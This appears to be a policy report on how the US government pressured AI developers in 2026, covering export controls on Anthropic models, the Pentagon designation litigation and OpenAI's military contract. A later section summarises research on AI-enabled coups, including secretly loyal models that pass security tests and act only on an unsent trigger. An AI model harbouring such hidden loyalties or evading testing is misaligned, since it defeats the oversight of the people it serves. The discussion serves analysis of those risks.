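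The order may not have been aimed at foreigners. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) calls it plausible that officials wanted to cut off Americans' access to Fable too, and used export controls because they were already available. Ballesteros and Lundblad (2026) mention similar reports in *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*, a post for the Oxford Internet Institute. The suspension is therefore weak evidence that Washington wanted to coerce its allies, though it is strong evidence that the executive could withdraw a commercial model worldwide in an evening, without a new law or a court order.

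How access returned shows more about Washington's treatment of allies. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 companies and institutions. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) describes them as American. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back worldwide the next day, but Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos.

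### How allies got access to Mythos, or didn't

Foreign banks had lagged in access to Mythos since April, when Anthropic gave an earlier version to selected organisations, including the American bank JPMorgan. On 21 April, people familiar with the plans told Reuters that European banks might get it within days or weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, asked for all institutions to have access, partly to keep competition fair.

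In mid-July the big British banks still had no date for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Cyprus Mail's *UK banks face cybersecurity risks amid restricted access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) cites Harriet Rees, an adviser appointed by the British finance ministry, as saying that very few banks in Britain had the model and that these were mainly the local operations of American lenders. Two banks in London facing the same hackers could therefore have different defences because one had its headquarters in New York. Anthropic said at the time that it had begun to supply organisations outside the United States.

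Anthropic proposed giving the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos in late May, but the two sides argued for months about the type and scope of that access. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1. Even a close ally that had helped with testing had no assurance of getting the next version. According to a person familiar with the matter, the British government's AI safety institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either, although it had been among the first outside the United States to test the original Mythos and had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

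Washington is only partly responsible for these delays. Anthropic restricted Mythos before the government gave any order, because hackers could use it to break into systems as easily as defenders could use it to protect them. The negotiations with ENISA had also begun before the June directive, which then complicated them. Whether the company or the government refuses access makes little difference to a bank in Frankfurt, but it matters when judging a partnership. A government's refusal is an exercise of one country's power over another, while a company's refusal is an exercise of corporate power, which a treaty with Washington would do little to limit.

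Some American politicians think the government went too far. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, said in November that it should not have withheld Mythos from its allies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that the June order had barred Australian security agencies and Australians working on AI in the United States. David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, welcomed her view but understood why Americans would be careful with such a powerful tool.

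### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

A country can also depend on a foreign AI company for information about accidents, even if it has bought nothing from that company. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents compromised systems of the Australian and Canadian governments and Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. In Australia, an agent breached a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

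A health department can see unusual traffic on its own website, but it cannot see which company's agent sent it, what the agent was trying to do or what it did with the data. OpenAI holds the records that would show this. Australian officials therefore need the company to tell them promptly, or need the US government to make it do so. An Australian law on reporting incidents could impose fines afterwards, but Australian inspectors could not enter a data centre in Texas to read the logs. The incident channel that the United States agreed with China in September would not help Australia, because it connects only those two governments.

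### Whether the dependence is worth it

A buyer may reasonably accept this dependence. The AI Frontiers commentary favours European independence but still regards access to frontier models as essential for defending networks, because defenders need to find flaws before attackers do. A country that refused Mythos to stay independent would therefore be easier to hack.

Depending on the American service is the better choice for a buyer as long as *b* is greater than *p* × *L*, where *b* is the yearly benefit of the service over the best independent alternative, *p* is the chance of a cut-off in any year, and *L* is the loss if one happens. With invented numbers, if the service is worth an extra $4 million a year and a cut-off would cost $40 million, the buyer is better off depending on it if the chance of a cut-off is below 10% a year.

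But *L* grows as more offices adopt the service. If it doubles to $80 million while the benefit stays the same, the acceptable risk falls to 5%. A decision that was sensible in the first year can become a bad one without anyone making a new decision, and by then leaving also costs more.

Most users lost little in June 2026. AI Frontiers notes that Europeans could do most of the same work with other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover. It also notes that European governments had not yet built leading American models deeply into their administration or critical infrastructure. The same shutdown in five years could be much worse.

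Using several suppliers lowers the loss if a single government action can't cut them all off. A second American company was enough in June, because the order named only Anthropic's models. A second American company would not help if Washington restricted all American frontier models, or imposed sanctions on the customer itself, as it did with Khan. The customer would then need a supplier under another government, or a model it can run itself. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones in September. That delay would matter less to a ministry that wants to summarise letters than to a bank whose attackers have the newest tools.

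Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Rees suggested that Britain build relationships with AI companies in China as well as France. Relying on Chinese companies creates its own dependence, because Beijing can tell them to stop serving a customer or to stop publishing weights. China also has few chips to offer. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main producer, to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A country that chose a Chinese data centre would be relying on Beijing to spare chips that Chinese companies want. Downloading a Chinese model and running it on hardware the country already owns carries much less of this risk, though some models would still have a political slant.

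Allies also have leverage, because the supply chain for advanced chips runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and American companies need foreign revenue. AI Frontiers concludes that the United States cannot keep restricting its models for countries whose components it needs. Ballesteros and Lundblad are less hopeful. They write that large customers mainly influence companies that want to keep them, and have much less influence over a government acting on security grounds. The June order supports their argument, since Anthropic opposed it and had hundreds of millions of users to lose, but still complied within hours.

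### What Europe and other middle powers have done

Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the suspension to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Within three days of the suspension, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called it a further step towards normalising cut-offs of foreign services. The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures must not be "discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reported.

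Brussels has also proposed a package of measures on technological sovereignty. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* observes that the package targets the United States with the same approach that American officials and others had urged Europe to take against Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Washington had spent years teaching its allies this approach, which is to ask what a foreign government could make a supplier do.

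Progress on alternatives has been slow. The EU has scaled down its plans for "AI gigafactories", large public-private data centres, and has repeatedly delayed its Cloud and AI Development Act. *Compute Forecast*, from the scenario project Europe 2031, predicts that Europe will have only about 5% of the world's compute in 2031. Money is the main obstacle. AI Frontiers notes that Meta plans to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's entire defence budget, yet its models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

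Britain has combined domestic investment with closer supervision. In July its finance minister, Rachel Reeves, announced what she called a serious plan for AI sovereignty. Britain also designated four American cloud companies as "critical" to its financial sector that month, which puts them under the supervision of its financial regulators. Rohit Dhawan, another of the ministry's advisers, wants to add AI companies. British regulators could then require a supplier to prepare for failures, and might learn of problems sooner, but they could not overrule an order from the American government.

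Other responses try to make foreign companies need the host country. AI Frontiers suggests that Europe offer data centres to American developers, which are short of compute. Anthropic, for example, agreed in May to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month for capacity. Anthropic is considering Australia, among other countries, as a second location for training its models. As the Herfindahl example shows, training there would change where the compute is but not who operates it. But a company with billions of dollars of equipment in Australia would have a strong reason to argue Australia's case in Washington.

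Companies outside the two leading countries have begun to merge, as the Canadian developer Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha did. AI Frontiers proposes that governments go further by pooling their purchases, as European states did for the Eurofighter aircraft, which would lead towards jointly owned projects.

Ballesteros and Lundblad propose the cheaper step of writing continuity of service into contracts. A government could require continued access, the right to move its data and software elsewhere, a fallback if the supplier withdraws the service, and real penalties for making it unavailable. The penalties would deter a supplier from dropping a customer for commercial reasons, but they would probably fail against an American export order, because the supplier would rather pay a penalty in Europe than break the law at home. The fallback and the right to move are more useful because they reduce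 the damage no matter who caused the cut-off.

Many governments are supporting data centres that they call sovereign. According to Epoch AI, such projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and companies rather than states appear to own most of them. They can bring the operator under local law more fully than an American cloud service can, but they run on American chips, which the US government can still withhold.

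## What the government can demand of the companies it works with

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5, and the company complied within hours. It had already spent months fighting the same government over a contract because it would not let the military use Claude for everything the law allows. The contract dispute is the best evidence so far of what a developer risks when it works with a government and then refuses a request.

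### What each side can use

A government is a customer, and like any customer it can set terms or buy elsewhere. But it can also forbid other people to deal with a company, which no ordinary customer can do. The US government has used or threatened all of these levers since the start of 2026:

| Lever | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Sets terms for a supplier, or ends the purchase | A Pentagon policy puts "any lawful use" into every AI contract |
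| Procurement ban | Stops agencies from buying | President Trump tells every agency to stop using Claude |
| Security designation | Shuts a supplier out of sensitive systems, even as a subcontractor | The Pentagon names Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| Export control | Blocks sales or access by foreigners | The June order on Fable and Mythos |
| Emergency power | Compels a company to supply | The defence secretary threatens to use the Defense Production Act |
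| Public favour | Helps or damages a company's business | Export support for chosen companies; Trump's attacks on Anthropic |

The Defense Production Act is a law from the Korean War that lets the president direct private companies' output towards national defence.

A developer has fewer options. It can decline a contract or write limits into its usage terms, though terms alone depend on the customer's honesty. It can also run the model on its own servers, where it can watch for forbidden uses and block them. If its model is hard to replace, officials have a reason to compromise.

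How easily a government can replace a supplier can change quickly. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. Within ten days White House officials were discussing how to work with the company, which the Pentagon had designated a security risk six weeks earlier.

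### The two uses Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute and sets out the facts neither side contested. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

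Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its commercial ones. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding. Anthropic could not enforce either ban technically, because it handed over the model and could not see what the Pentagon typed into it.

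In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, one on surveillance and one on weapons. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He objected to the weapons use because he did not think Claude was reliable enough yet to do the job safely. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

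The private negotiations stayed polite while both sides made their case in public. On 9 January Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include the phrase "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

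Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as answering other customers' emails.

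The official justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that the company wanted an approval role in operations. By this, he later said, he meant that Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to their two limits if the Pentagon called them in real time. If that is accurate, his practical objection is fair, because an officer under fire cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. But on 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as hostile, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

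More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that losing its business with federal agencies and defence contractors could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

### Two courts and two laws

*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that Hegseth had sent two letters, each relying on a different law. Anthropic therefore had to sue twice. In California, Lin blocked the measures on 26 March while the case continued. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. In its order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court wrote that Anthropic's refusal had prompted Hegseth's decision. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained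 risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during the war with Iran.

The final rulings also conflict. This account of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning relies mainly on *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical summary for government contractors by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
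|---|---|---|
| Decided by | Judge Lin | Three judges, 2–1 |
| What counts as a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | A person may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Must the government show bad intent? | In effect yes, and it did not | No |
| Free speech | Officials punished Anthropic for criticising them | Officials reacted to failed negotiations and not to speech |
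| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply | The urgency of war excused the shortcut |
| Result | Designation, boycott and agency bans unlawful | Designation stands |

The judges disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, but also because they read the same events differently. By the summer the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military systems, and argued instead that the company might tamper with the next version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and that its lawyers had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. That left the government's lack of trust in Anthropic, which she traced to the company's public criticism.

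The D.C. Circuit majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority also thought that built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The judges wrote that the department had "ample support" for its view, as quoted in Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

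Lin's reading is convincing on the ban on doing business with Anthropic. Fear of sabotaged military software doesn't explain why a boot maker should stop using Claude in its own office, and the law Hegseth cited gave him no power to require it. The Pentagon had a stronger case for keeping Claude out of weapons systems, because a customer may reasonably worry about relying on a supplier it is in open conflict with. But it could have acted on that worry by ending the contract. The legal blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon invoked a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

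Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had clearly exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop buying from the company. In her view, the order was unlawful because it punished speech and came without fair procedure. A president who gave the same instruction quietly, with a plausible reason and some notice, might well win in court.

Both rulings were in force at the end of November 2026. The government had to obey Lin's order, so civilian agencies could use Claude and the wider boycott was void. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld applied to the Pentagon's purchases, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors may have to report where they use Claude in government work and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. Whether these restrictions cover a contractor's payroll or marketing department will depend on the case.

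Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

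Neither side has softened its position. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two in the California record, which the government did not dispute there. Michael also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", but the same article, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

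The designation has not ruined Anthropic, which Michael's interviewer valued at almost $2 trillion. But the company grew while Lin's orders were blocking the harshest measures, so its success is weak evidence of what the government could do to a developer if no court intervened.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* cites a *New York Times* report that Sam Altman approached Michael the day after the ultimatum and the two had a framework within 24 hours. It allowed "all lawful" uses, the wording Anthropic had refused. After employees objected and some users switched to Claude, Altman admitted that the announcement had been rushed, and on 2 March OpenAI published an amendment.

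The relevant parts appear in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026):

| Subject | Original terms | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | No change announced |
| Americans' private information | No "unconstrained monitoring" | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with data bought from companies |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | No stated exclusion | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement |
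| Autonomous weapons | No independent control by AI where law or department policy requires human control | No change announced |

The amendment is an improvement. The original text seemed to permit monitoring of Americans as long as it was constrained in some way. It also did not mention the location records and browsing histories that private companies sell, which American agencies have often bought without a warrant. The new text names such data. The exclusion of the NSA is less firm, because OpenAI says the department "affirmed" it, and it does not appear in the two new clauses that OpenAI quotes.

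The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", which the department understands to rule out "deliberate" tracking. An analyst who sets out to follow an American journalist would break that promise. But an analyst who buys a month of phone locations in Houston to find a foreign agent's contacts could say that he intended to watch only one foreigner, even if the data covered 50,000 residents. A later search of the same data for a particular resident would look deliberate, but the clause does not specify how to treat information about Americans collected for another reason.

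The ban also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", followed by a list that includes the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. This could mean that the department must obey both those laws and the ban, or that the ban prohibits only surveillance those laws already prohibit. The mention of purchased data favours the stricter interpretation, because that clause would add little if it prohibited only what was already illegal. But a government lawyer could argue for the looser one, and the word "lawful" elsewhere in the contract would support that argument.

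OpenAI says the agreement fixes today's surveillance and weapons rules in place, even if the government later changes them. But the published passages give a date for only one document, a January 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites for testing requirements. The clause that keeps AI from directing weapons on its own applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. Anthropic's ban did not depend on Pentagon policy.

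Finally, the protection covers "U.S. persons and nationals". In American surveillance law, a US person is usually a citizen, a permanent resident, or an American company or association. A Canadian student in Boston on a visa is probably not covered, and neither are most people living in Chile or Estonia, whose governments have agreements with OpenAI. OpenAI's general red lines forbid using its models for mass surveillance of anyone, but in the published contract the Pentagon makes that promise only about Americans. Anthropic's limit on surveillance had the same gap, so the dispute was not about whether American agencies could use these models to watch foreign citizens.

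### Who can check

OpenAI argues that its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's did, and it has a good case on technical control. It runs the model on cloud servers, with automatic filters that it can update, and places staff with security clearances alongside the military's users. These arrangements give OpenAI visibility into how the model is used, which Anthropic did not have.

The filters have limits, though, because a request to find patterns in a table of phone locations looks much the same whether the phones belong to soldiers abroad or protesters in Portland, especially if the user has removed the names. OpenAI also argues that a cloud service cannot power fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. That holds for a missile that must react in milliseconds or loses its radio link, but it is less convincing for a system that has time to send images to a data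 centre and wait for an answer.

If cleared staff see a violation, secrecy law will probably stop them from telling the public. Outsiders can read only the parts of the contract that OpenAI chose to publish. According to TechRadar, Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that layers of opacity will make it much harder for people to understand what military AI does in war. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled messaging that week had raised more questions about how willing the company was to do the government's bidding.

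OpenAI's remedy for a violation is to end the contract, which looks riskier after the D.C. Circuit's ruling than it did in March. The court treated Anthropic's theoretical ability to alter future versions of Claude as part of the danger. OpenAI has far more control than that, because it operates the service and can change the filters at any time. If it used this control to stop a military programme, Hegseth could call it a supply-chain risk on stronger grounds than he had against Anthropic. The safeguards are therefore much less useful when the secretary himself wants the forbidden use than when a user is careless or unauthorised.

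The agreement also weakens the Pentagon's explanation of its conduct towards Anthropic. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of a largely hypothetical potential for interference, while giving OpenAI a real ability to intervene. A defender of the Pentagon could reply that OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" and so had given no sign that it would interfere. On that view, the Pentagon cared more about whether the supplier would cooperate than about the technology.

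### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Supporters of the Pentagon hold that elected governments, not companies, should set military policy, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026) gives a more careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He agrees with Lin that invoking national security must not end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier staying in a critical role while reserving control over lawful uses.

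Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, also considered it the secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology. This is a serious argument about corporate power, because people who admire Anthropic's two limits might feel differently about a company that refused to help defend Taiwan because it had factories in China.

The other view is that a government that can punish companies for refusing its demands removes a check on its own power. If AI takes over work that people could once refuse to do, as Amodei fears, suppliers may be among the few left who can refuse. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, argued that a contractor does not pose a supply-chain risk, as the law defines it, by enforcing its limits openly and honestly, ABC News reports. Anthropic says in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually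 unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

This view has support well beyond Silicon Valley. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor that won't send staff into a war zone without adequate protection is now a supply-chain risk too. At the California hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether the government could cancel a contract purely to stop criticism of the president.

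These views conflict less than they seem to. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier, and Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies. If Anthropic will not provide a service, an elected government can buy it from OpenAI, and the military remains under democratic control. The principle that officials set military policy justifies ending the contract, but not warning the rest of the economy away from the company, unless the government really fears sabotage.

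The first view also treats the executive as the whole elected government. Congress has not decided whether the military may use AI to analyse purchased data on millions of Americans, and "all lawful uses" lets officials do anything older laws don't prohibit. According to The Decoder, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who supported the amended contract, wrote that nobody's safety should depend on trusting AI companies or intelligence agencies. He wants democratic institutions to close the gaps before those agencies get access.

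Refusal by companies is a weak check when there are several suppliers, because the government needs only one to agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers could each do a job and that each independently has a 70% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is only about 17% (0.7⁵). If fear of punishment lowers each company's chance of refusing to 30%, that falls to about 0.2%. In February the Pentagon had another supplier within days, so Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the uses the company objected to, though it did start the public argument that led OpenAI to amend its contract.

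### What the companies received in return

Four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, the company joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a White House accord on AI safety. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. The companies accepted some public expectations and, for now, avoided binding duties in the same areas. The accord leaves Trump free to decide how hard to press a company that falls short.

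In November, Hindustan Times, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the administration expected to name its "national champions" within a week, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The title may only mean membership of one of the 33 export consortia the Commerce Department named that month, and a separate award to all three companies has not been confirmed. If Anthropic does receive the title, one government department will be helping it sell a product abroad that another department considers too risky to buy.

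There is some evidence that the companies gained influence over the state. OpenAI got new contract language within days. The Pentagon planned a working group where its officials would discuss privacy and national security with AI developers and cloud providers. Those companies could shape policy before Congress or the public hears about it. Mythos gave Anthropic a way back into talks with the White House after the president had sworn never to do business with the company again.

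The companies did not prevail on the decisions that officials cared about most. OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic and asked it to settle the dispute, but Hegseth signed the designation anyway. Six weeks of talks about Mythos in the spring did not prevent the June export order. Officials can also delay or withhold the benefits of being a champion, such as faster export licences and help with federal financing. A developer waiting for approval of a large foreign sale therefore has one more reason to agree to the Pentagon's next request.

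## How AI can concentrate power inside a democracy

When Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, the Pentagon found another AI supplier within days. Governments cannot replace soldiers, officials and workers so easily, which restrains them. A president who wants to do something unlawful needs lawyers to draft the order, officials to process it, soldiers or police to carry it out, and workers to keep the power stations running in the meantime. Any of them can refuse, stall or call a journalist.

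In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to the reluctance of soldiers and police and to the citizens who had resisted.

As Amodei warned, AI that could do even some of these people's jobs would weaken the check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seizing a capital takes 10,000 people and a plotter can count on 1,000. If AI does nine tenths of the work, those 1,000 are enough. Strikes would also lose force, because workers cannot pressure a government by withholding labour it no longer needs.

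People also decide individually whether to refuse an order, and a few officers who refuse may inspire others. A thousand copies of one AI model will tend to respond alike, so whoever decides how the model treats unlawful orders decides for all of them. An automated force could be more law-abiding than a human one if the model reliably refuses such orders, and far more dangerous if it reliably obeys. Nobody can staff an army or a ministry with today's models, so this argument applies to systems that developers are still trying to build.

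### Three ways AI could enable a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors.

The first way is through AI that is loyal to an individual. A president or general could openly replace staff with systems that obey him personally. Drones that follow the commander-in-chief's orders would look like part of an ordinary chain of command until he gave an unlawful order.

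A plotter who relies on hidden loyalties in AI is more likely to run an AI company or project. He has the system trained to serve its customers normally while secretly serving him. It passes the military's security tests, spreads through the armed forces and acts when he needs it. If AI systems help to build their successors, a secretly loyal one could make its successors loyal to him too.

The third factor is exclusive access to advanced capabilities. A few officials or executives might have AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and hacking. They could use these advantages to gain power in stages, without needing an army at first.

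A government partnership can affect each factor in both directions:

| Risk factor | How a partnership can raise it | How a partnership can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to individuals | It puts AI into military and administrative jobs under the executive's orders | The contract can require models to put the law above any official's orders |
| Hidden loyalties | It carries a company's models into sensitive systems | Government testers can examine the models, and buying from several companies limits the reach of each |
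| Exclusive access | Officials get systems that few others can use | The company can give Congress, the courts and outside researchers access too |

A partnership most clearly raises the first risk, since its purpose is usually to put AI to work for the executive. A contract for "all lawful purposes" does little to lower that risk, because it leaves open who will decide whether a given order is lawful.

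Government testing should lower the risk that a company's leaders plant a hidden loyalty in a model. But a model could pass every test if the loyalty only affects its behavior after a signal that the testers never send. Testing also offers no protection if the officials in charge of it asked for the loyalty themselves.

Exclusive access is harder to deal with, because good safety practice can lead to it. The limits on access to Mythos, for example, were meant to keep it from hackers but also left most defenders without it. Giving only the president's staff a system that can break into any network creates a different danger from giving it to everyone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing such systems with several institutions that can watch one another, which avoids both a public release and a monopoly.

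### One Western project or several

Some proposals would merge the Western efforts to build AGI into a single project, probably tied closely to the US government. That would be about as close as a partnership could get. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) assesses the idea in a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

Security is the best reason to merge AI projects. If five companies each faced an independent 5% risk of having their model weights stolen (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). A single project with the same defences would face a 5% risk, and it could probably build better defences, including with help from government security agencies. But it would also be a more tempting target, and Forethought expects it to attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences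 were ready. In this example, those attacks would have to raise its risk from 5% to more than about 23% before five separate companies became safer.

Merging would also stop Western companies from cutting corners to beat one another. That benefit may be smaller than it looks, because regulation could restrain the companies without a merger, and teams inside one project might still compete. Rivalry also leads companies to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible.

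Pooling Western chips in a merged American project might lengthen the US lead over China and leave more time for safety work. But the lead might shrink if China responded by merging its own projects, or if the large American project became slower and more bureaucratic. Forethought adds that Washington would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time if it had justified the merger as a way to beat China.

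The main argument against merging AI projects is that competitors check one another without being ordered to. A rival's engineers are among the few outsiders who could recognise a hidden loyalty in a company's AI, and they have a commercial reason to expose it. A company with competitors also has to sell its better systems to keep up, which keeps the rest of society from falling far behind. The restricted release of Mythos shows that competition does not always have this effect, but a single project would not face that pressure at all. It would probably also be closer to the White House, because the government could give all its limited attention to the same people.

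The designers of a single project could try to reproduce these checks by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, publishing its risk assessments, and forbidding it to lobby or invest in the media. They could even restrict it to the first and most expensive stage of training and leave the rest to private companies. Forethought objects that whoever controlled the project could reverse such rules, because they would be matters of policy, whereas companies in a competitive market need to satisfy customers to survive. Forethought also asks what would make a project obey its rules once it became extremely powerful.

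Forethought concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. The conclusion is reasonable if the companies would otherwise act independently, which is harder when one government can punish any of them. Keeping five companies separate still gives thieves five targets, but the companies may not act as separate checks on the executive if they all fear the same defence secretary.

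### Whether the partner stays democratic

The case for partnership depends on the partner being a democracy and remaining one. Two organisations that assess countries every year lowered their scores for the United States in 2025, by very different amounts.

| | V-Dem | Freedom House |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Liberal democracy: elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive | Political rights and civil liberties |
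| Who provides the judgements | Usually five or more experts on each indicator | Its report team, drawing on local experts |
| US score for 2024 | 0.75 out of 1 | 84 out of 100 |
| US score for 2025 | 0.57 | 81 |
| Status in 2025 | 51st of 179 countries; no longer a "liberal democracy" | Still "Free" |

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the American decline to the concentration of power in the presidency. The report comes from V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, and the Altman cited is the political scientist David Altman, not OpenAI's chief executive. V-Dem's score for the legislature's constraints on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest in more than a century, while the score for the courts' constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

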